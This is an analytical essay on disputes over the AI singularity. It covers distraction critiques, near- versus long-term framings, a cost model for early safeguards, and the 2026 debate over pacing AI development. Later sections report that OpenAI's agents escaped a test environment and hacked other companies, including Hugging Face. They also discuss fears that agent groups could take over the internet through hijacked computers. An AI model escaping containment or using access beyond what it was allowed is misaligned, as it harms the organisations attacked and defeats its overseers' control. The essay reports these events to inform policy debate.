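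Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal for scientists. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. In the one they call the goal lottery, luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal with too little scientific, engineering or social merit. Their example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about outperforming people at "economically valuable work" and so reduces a question about what AI is for to a question about money. Researchers have chosen badly before, neglecting deep learning for decades while companies invested in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. In another trap, generality debt, developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do.

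Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather see researchers pursue many specific goals, with more disciplines and communities helping to choose them. Their argument doesn't depend on when or whether AGI arrives, since a field could pursue AGI for bad reasons and still build it.

Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, says in Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* that the money going to AGI and its long-term effects is "taking away from the problems that actually matter". The article's examples of those problems include racist and false output, copyright breaches and lost jobs.

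### Three claims in one complaint

Critics who call the singularity a distraction may mean that the forecast is false, that it matters less than present harms even if it is true, or that it serves the interests of the people who make it. Only critics who call the forecast false might be denying that the singularity will arrive, and even they may dispute only the date.

Gebru comes close to calling the idea of a singularity false when she tells people not to "buy into this super intelligence hype". But she is talking mostly about what companies claim for the products they sell now, and a company can oversell today's products even if much better ones are coming. In the abstract of their paper, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres complain that researchers work towards AGI without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it, but they don't say there whether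 anyone can.

The abstract's main argument is that engineers can test the safety of a system that has a specific application, but nobody can properly test one whose task is undefined. If AGI did arrive, this would be a reason to expect trouble from it, so the argument supports a high estimate of severity. Roman Yampolskiy, who fears the singularity, reasons similarly. He told Popular Science that nobody will be able to predict reliably what an AGI will do, so nobody will be able to control it, and that the only way to win is not to build one. Gebru also opposes building one.

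Singh objects to the priority the singularity gets. He calls AGI and the singularity "interesting academic things to be thinking about", and he expects AI to change society in many ways that don't depend on crossing a threshold. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and the connections between them.

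One reason to object to the attention is that money and time are limited, so people have to rank their concerns, and their ranking depends partly on whom they count. Torres, a former longtermist, explains how longtermists arrive at theirs. About 1.3 billion people now live in severe poverty, but by one estimate 10^58 people could live in the future. If that is right, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives on average, hundreds of millions of times the number of poor people alive today. Present harms then rank lower under almost any forecast. A critic can reject this ranking without disputing any forecast, for example because she thinks people owe more to those already living.

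A critic who counts only people alive today still can't ignore the forecast. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people within twenty years. The expected toll is 80 million, which is enormous. If such an AI were not expected until 2300, the critic would have little reason to worry about it. The claim that "it matters less now" may therefore rest on an unstated belief that the singularity is far off.

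Gebru also argues that the forecast suits the people who make it. She calls the ideology behind AGI a "secular religion" that fits the needs of large corporations, because it gives billionaires the task of saving humanity and lets them treat racial discrimination in their own factories as minor. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to a commercial motive in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

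A forecast can be true even if the forecaster profits from making it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and then hears the head of an AI company predict it. If company heads would make that prediction 90% of the time whether or not AGI was coming, she should stay at 30%. If they would make it 90% of the time when AGI was coming and 60% of the time when it wasn't, she should move up to about 39%. She should move below 30% only if company heads are more likely to predict AGI when it is not coming. That might be true if, for example, firms with disappointing products had the greatest need to excite investors, but a critic would have to argue for it.

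Optimists make the same accusation against the people who worry. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen, who says that some of the alarm comes from chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI and would profit from less regulation. A motive isn't enough to refute a forecast, because it would refute both his optimism and the executives' alarm, and one of them must be right about whether the danger is serious.

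### Four differences behind "near-term" and "long-term"

The labels "near-term" and "long-term", often used for the two camps in this dispute, confuse forecasts with concerns. Even as labels for concerns, they combine four separate choices, each a matter of degree, as Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) show in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. A researcher may study current AI or much more advanced AI (capabilities), and its immediate or distant effects (impacts). She may prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones (certainty), and she may care about harm at every scale or concentrate on the largest harms (extremity).

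Gebru and Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, differ on each of them:

| | Gebru | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems already in use, such as Whisper and face recognition | Superintelligence |
| Impacts | Mostly immediate, though some could last for generations | The whole future of humanity |
| Certainty | Harms with known victims | An event that nobody has yet observed |
| Extremity | Harm to one worker, one student or one language community | Human extinction |

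Many combinations of positions are possible, although two people at opposite ends of every row look like members of two camps. Gebru's own work includes a mixed case, her admiration for Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand group that collects recordings to help revive the Māori language. The technology exists now, but whether a language survives will still matter in a hundred years. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such questions because the questions fit neither camp. Another example is whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent. They say most of their own research falls between the camps.

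The usual definitions of near-term and long-term issues also overlap. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote one that defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more strongly, once AI is far more advanced. Surveillance fits both, because governments already use AI to watch people, and better AI would let them watch far more closely.

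A different forecast would change Bostrom's position on only some of the rows. If superintelligence were expected in 2030, his concern would become urgent and the relevant systems would be closer to those in use, but extinction would be just as extreme. Gebru's position could stay the same, since a biased system harms people whatever year AGI arrives.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask why people choose as they do. Some want to help the worst-off first and would work on social justice whatever the forecast. Others doubt that anyone can usefully work on a problem so far in the future. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he doesn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he doesn't worry about overpopulation on Mars: nobody has set foot there yet, so nobody can work on the problem productively. His objection would no longer apply if researchers found useful work to do now, even if they still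 expected advanced AI at the same date.

### Whether the two groups can cooperate

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thinks they are arguing about the wrong thing. He would instead divide the field by motive, into "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is interesting, and "societalists", who develop it to benefit society. Gebru and Bostrom would then be on the same side, against researchers who give little thought to consequences. Baum proposes that societalists work together to change the field's norms, support safer designs, and pass policies that cover both present and future AI.

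Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise call the perceived disconnect a mistake. They think problems such as privacy and bias are connected in many ways to the less certain risks of superhuman AI, and that researchers on each side have good reason to take the other seriously. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears discrimination could both want outside inspectors in AI companies without agreeing on which fear matters more.

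Many present-harm critics answer that the two sides compete for resources, whatever they have in common. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru says that people who worried about superintelligence were once a fringe she could avoid, but are now behind much of the funding in her field. She gives the example of Anthropic, which she says received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

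Her most detailed example is about translation. When Meta announced a single model for 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small African language-technology groups to close, because "Facebook has solved it". Some customers told the groups to come back when they covered more languages. According to Gebru, people at OpenAI warned the groups that its models would soon put them out of business and offered to buy their data cheaply.

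If Gebru's account is right, belief in large general models diverts money from small specialised ones. But Meta was advertising a translation model, and the investors were not reacting to a warning about extinction. They could have behaved the same way if nobody had ever predicted a singularity. Her example is therefore better evidence against the "one giant model" approach than against the people who worry about superintelligence, though she thinks the approach and the worry have the same origin.

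*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for similar gaps in the critics' general argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distracts from real harms. The paper suggests that causation may run the other way, with ChatGPT attracting the investment and the rapid development that followed making people worry about extinction. It also doubts that more investment must mean less attention to present harms, since companies want to protect their brands. It takes the charge more seriously where technology executives push for self-regulation instead of law, which could certainly distract from present harms.

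### Testing the distraction claim on readers

Part of the claim is that people who read about extinction may stop caring about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

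Each experiment had four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

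The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18.

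One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and they adjusted for the number of tests because a few would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect from a few headlines, but they can't rule out a small one, or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

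The ratings are also a poor guide to what participants believe about arrival, because the likelihood question covered only the next ten years.

The experiments also cannot settle where funding goes. A participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a foundation that spends its whole budget on one has nothing left for the other. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, not the investors, foundation boards, ministers and editors who make the decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

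Testing the claim about money requires knowing what funders would otherwise have done. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe. If it would otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics, researchers who study biased algorithms have lost nothing. If it previously spent the money on their work, they have lost $10 million a year, even if every member of its board still rates bias as a serious problem. Grant records from before and after ChatGPT's release, and interviews with the people who made the decisions, would be better evidence than any survey of newspaper readers.

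## How the kind of disagreement changes the policy debate

Governments have to decide which precautions to take and when, and doubts about the singularity's date point to different decisions than doubts about its severity. A sceptic who expects dangerous machines in seventy years can have a good reason to start preparing today, while one who expects nearly harmless machines in ten years may not.

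### What a head start is worth

Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to build and then cuts the loss from the arrival of superintelligent machines by 20%. A government can start building it now or in ten years. Starting now helps only if the machines arrive between years 10 and 20. If they arrive earlier, the safeguard won't be ready in either case, and if they arrive later, it will be ready even if the government waits.

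Let h be the chance that the machines arrive in any given year, if they haven't arrived already, and let L be the loss they would cause without the safeguard, in whatever unit one likes. The expected gain from starting now is:

Gain = [(1 − h)^10 − (1 − h)^20] × 0.2 × L

The part in square brackets is the chance of arrival between year 10 and year 20.

| Expectation | Yearly chance (h) | Loss (L) | Chance of arrival in years 10 to 20 | Gain from starting now |
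|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and severe | 7% | 50 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Late and severe | 1% | 50 | 8.6% | 0.86 |
| Early and mild | 7% | 5 | 25% | 0.25 |

If the singularity has a 7% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. If the yearly chance is 1%, it takes 69 years for arrival to become more likely than not. If starting early costs 0.5, someone who expects a late arrival should start now, but someone who expects early, mild effects should not.

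Dividing the loss by ten divides the gain by ten, but dividing the yearly chance of arrival by seven still leaves about a third of the gain, because someone who expects an early date also thinks the machines may well arrive before the safeguard is ready. At a yearly chance of 30%, the gain falls to 0.27, and the ten-year project is no longer worth doing. A slowdown that halved this chance to 15% would raise the gain to about 1.6. This is one reason people who expect dangerous machines very soon tend to ask for more time before anything else.

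The late date in the table is uncertain. Rodney Brooks, who expects AGI in about 2300, would gain nothing from starting now if he were sure that it won't arrive in the next twenty years. But an early start is worthwhile once the chance of arrival between years 10 and 20 exceeds 5%, so to justify waiting he would need to be more than 95% sure that AGI won't arrive in that decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a basis for policy. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can work out their odds from the deck. AI risk forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should set a budget from invented numbers. But the contrast between date and severity doesn't depend on the exact figures, and a government that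 decides to wait is also relying on a guess about the date.

The model excludes any good the safeguard does before the machines arrive and any benefits of AI that the safeguard delays. It also assumes that the loss is the same size in every year, and it gives a loss in fifteen years the same weight as a loss today. Discounting by 3% a year would cut the gain in the second row to about 0.55, barely above the cost.

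### Thorstad's policy conclusions

The model also leaves out an objection from Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion. He points out that safety work designed for today's systems may be useless for later ones, much as precautions for older rule-based programs would do little for neural networks. He adds that later generations will know more, have more money and, if all goes well, have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

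This objection can reverse the result for a late date. If a safeguard started now has only an even chance of suiting the machines that eventually arrive, the gain in the second row drops to 0.43, less than the cost. The objection is strongest against technical work on particular designs and weaker against training inspectors or setting up a channel between governments, which would be useful with many kinds of machine. And later generations are better placed only if they still have enough time when they start.

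Thorstad thinks people who argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion face two further difficulties. If powerful machines emerge slowly, rivals have time to compete with them and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system would take control of the world. And if the machines are less powerful, those making the argument have to explain how hacking, money and influence could together cause an existential catastrophe, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably would not. Both points lower the estimate of severity, but mainly for the worst outcomes. Governments regulate against much smaller disasters, so a law can be worth passing even if extinction is very unlikely.

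Thorstad's other example is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share any profits above a very high level. If the singularity hypothesis is true, he writes, such clauses deserve "herculean efforts" today. If AI develops more slowly or less dramatically, they are still important but less urgent. There is still a case for acting early, because a company gives up little by signing while enormous profits look unlikely, and will be much less willing to sign once it has them.

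### Which measures need which beliefs

People who disagree about the singularity can still support the same law if it doesn't depend on what they disagree about.

| Measure | Date it needs | Severity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing AI development | Near | Severe |
| Safety research for machines that don't exist yet | Any, if the work will still apply | Severe |
| Transparency, independent audits, incident reporting | None | None beyond the harms AI can already do |

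Slowing development gives up benefits now, so it makes sense only if the danger is both serious and fairly close. Long-range research gives up far less and can be worthwhile even if the danger is distant. The measures in the last row would help a regulator deal with both a faulty medical chatbot and a superintelligence, so even people who think AGI is impossible or the term is meaningless can support them.

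The teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, who disagree about almost everything after strong AGI, listed the policies they share in their joint statement in Asterisk. They wanted laws that people could agree on "regardless of the particular AI timeline that we may be in", and they endorsed these measures:

- Researchers should get more support for work on alignment, and nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence, because existing methods leave faults that tests miss.
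- Current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine systems both during and after training.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and give outside safety researchers legal protection.
- Governments should employ people who can test AI systems and follow what the industry is doing.
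- Governments should help AI spread through the economy, without forcing it into everything as fast as possible.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement inside AI companies.

Both teams endorse the last of these, although they disagree about whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion. They think secrecy would make rapid improvement dangerous if it happened, so they want information to flow out of the companies quickly.

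Some of the agreement is temporary. *AI 2027* might allow for handing important decisions to AI systems one day, after rigorous proof that they are safe. Agreement on auditing also leaves open what should happen when a system fails an audit. A regulator who can only publish the result needs no view about superintelligence, but one who can stop a company from training its next model has to judge how bad the danger is and how soon it might come, and the two sides disagree about both.

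### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, or restricting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, chip export controls or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download.

"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience measures into four groups. The first protects things that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government. The third includes early-warning systems, accident reports and help for defenders who want to use AI, which the paper calls "no regret" policies because they would help whatever becomes of AI. The fourth, which includes open model releases and competition between regulators, would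 help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

It is therefore hard to compromise on that last group. Open models spread power and give defenders the same tools as attackers, which is good if the main danger is people misusing AI. But if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, an openly released one can't be recalled. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

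They argue that restriction is hard to enforce and fails badly. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. A single leak could undo years of control. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products will also share the same weaknesses, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s.

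Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would put the effort into helping schools, hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, and into checking orders for synthetic DNA. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years and have become standard tools for defenders.

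They admit that such transitions can be painful, and that teenagers once brought down major websites before defences improved. Severity matters most here, because resilience works when society survives the initial damage and learns from it, as it did with computer worms. It is much less use against a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn. Timing matters too, because hospitals can't rebuild their defences in six months, and a few months' delay is worth more if hospitals use it well.

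Supporters of resilience policies acknowledge that governments have neglected them. These policies need money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting a few companies may need only a presidential order. In May 2026, supporters could point to no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate supported.

Opponents can also reach the same policies from the opposite premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy precisely because AI is not normal, since the West would be at risk if it slowed its defences while adversaries improved their attacks.

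### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described these as tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

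The letter's case for being able to pace AI assumes that AI could do serious harm, but not that it will do so by a particular date. OpenAI's endorsement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". He argued that without groundwork it would then be too late, which is the same reasoning as the lead-time calculation. Someone who expects the singularity to come late but sees a modest chance of it coming early could sign.

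Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that pacing may be needed to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor might recognise this reasoning, which presents slowing down as a way to gain time for resilience. Slowing down and building resilience need not conflict if the time gained is enough to be useful.

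In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models now, though not for halting it (Amodei, 2026). He was concerned about speed, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and about harm, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

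His proposal therefore depends on a near date and severe effects, but not on superintelligence or extinction. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments to agree on limits to the pace of development and to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access.

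Mark Zuckerberg disagreed about the remedy. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. This argument is about control, and its strength doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence arrives. It works if each company can recognise its own dangerous models and is willing to hold them back. The prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline is a reason to doubt that companies would be willing. Two companies may each prefer that both slow down, but each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

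President Trump's objection concerned rivalry with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Trump does not seem to doubt that powerful AI will arrive or that its effects will be large. The harm he fears most is that another country gets there first. Amodei also takes that danger seriously and wants tighter limits on the advanced chips China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

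Whether a slowdown would give China the lead is partly an empirical question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held models back for six more months, Chinese companies would also wait longer for models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are rough estimates, but they make Amodei's "year or two" look ambitious, because even a 14-month lead would cover only one of those years if China didn't slow down at all.

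On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main measures as internal and external auditors who assess safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg both signed, as did Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Nvidia. They could all sign because auditing doesn't require them to agree about when the singularity will arrive or how severe its effects will be. The accord also commits them to little, since it has no legal force.

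The dispute has since moved towards Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider power to pace the frontier. It still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

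The case for the speed limit depends on whether AI can set off runaway self-improvement, which Thorstad and Good disagree about. If Thorstad is right, there would be no runaway to restrain, so the limit would hold back little and its main burden would be enforcement. It would needlessly hold back the most progress if self-improvement turned out to be both fast and harmless.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei, thezvi supports risk reports and audits but asks what would make them effective, since a company could write its report just to satisfy the rules. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

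Three bills before Congress are meant to supply that force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

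Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before harm occurs, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law would act in advance, but it would go through Congress. Whether it burdens people who are not responsible depends on the danger. If a criminal misuses a model, its developer is only indirectly responsible. OpenAI was more directly responsible in July, when it was running its own systems and they broke into Hugging Face.

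### Does believing in the singularity bring it closer?

Fisher and Severini think that belief in AGI is partly responsible for the race to build it. A company or government that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong motive to build it first, because otherwise somebody else will. Its rivals see it hurry and do the same. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They argue that more doubt would leave governments and others room to decide what happens.

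Trump's remark fits this account, and so does thezvi's complaint that Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race. The argument is also a good answer to anyone who opposes regulation on the grounds that "nobody can stop it", because if the race depends on people's choices, different choices could slow it.

But if Landgrebe and Smith are right that the machine a singularity requires is impossible, companies could race for a century without building it, whatever they believe. If it is possible, belief mainly changes the date, unless people would otherwise never build it.

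Companies can also race without being certain that AGI will arrive. If being first is worth 100 to a company and racing costs it 10, it will race if it thinks it has more than a one in ten chance of winning. Persuading its directors that AGI is only 60% likely, instead of inevitable, may not change its decision. Companies also earn money from the models they build along the way, whatever they believe about AGI.

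Belief in the danger can also lead people to support a slowdown rather than a race. Many of the people who asked for a slowdown in 2026 were building the most advanced systems and expected them to become much more powerful. Someone who thought AGI impossible would have had little reason to sign their letter. Doubting that AGI will arrive may reduce the urge to race, but it can also reduce support for agreements that would end a race already under way.

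### How "not soon" becomes "not a risk"

Etzioni treated the distant dates in his 2016 survey as reassuring, a mistake that is easy to make in a policy debate. A minister might ask an expert whether superintelligence is a danger, hear that it is probably seventy years off, and drop the subject, taking the answer as a "no". But the expert's answer matches the second row of the first table in this section, where starting a ten-year project now is worth more than it costs. She may have meant only to calm a panic about next year, without making any claim about the next half-century.

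If the yearly chance is a constant 1%, the case for starting work on a safeguard is as strong after ten quiet years as it was before them. The minister will wrongly feel vindicated for waiting, and there will still be no safeguard.

People also make the reverse error, and hear "this is a risk" as "this will happen soon". AP quotes Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", but the estimate, as quoted, has no date. A listener who assumes it refers to the next few years will expect an emergency, and may later dismiss the warning as a false alarm if none comes. Similarly, a newspaper could report a signature on "Pacing the Frontier" as a prediction of imminent disaster, though the signer may only want a way to slow AI development in case it is needed.

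News of faster progress is mainly evidence about when the machines will arrive, so treating "soon" as "dangerous" is a related error. A lawmaker deciding whether to fund a ten-year project or halt a training run therefore has to ask an expert both how likely the machines are to arrive in each coming decade and how much damage they would do if they arrived then.

Amodei will have been wrong about how quickly the danger of hijacked computers was growing if nobody has a group of agents capable of such an attack by September 2027. That would weaken the case for an immediate slowdown, but it would not show that such a group would be harmless if somebody built one in 2035.
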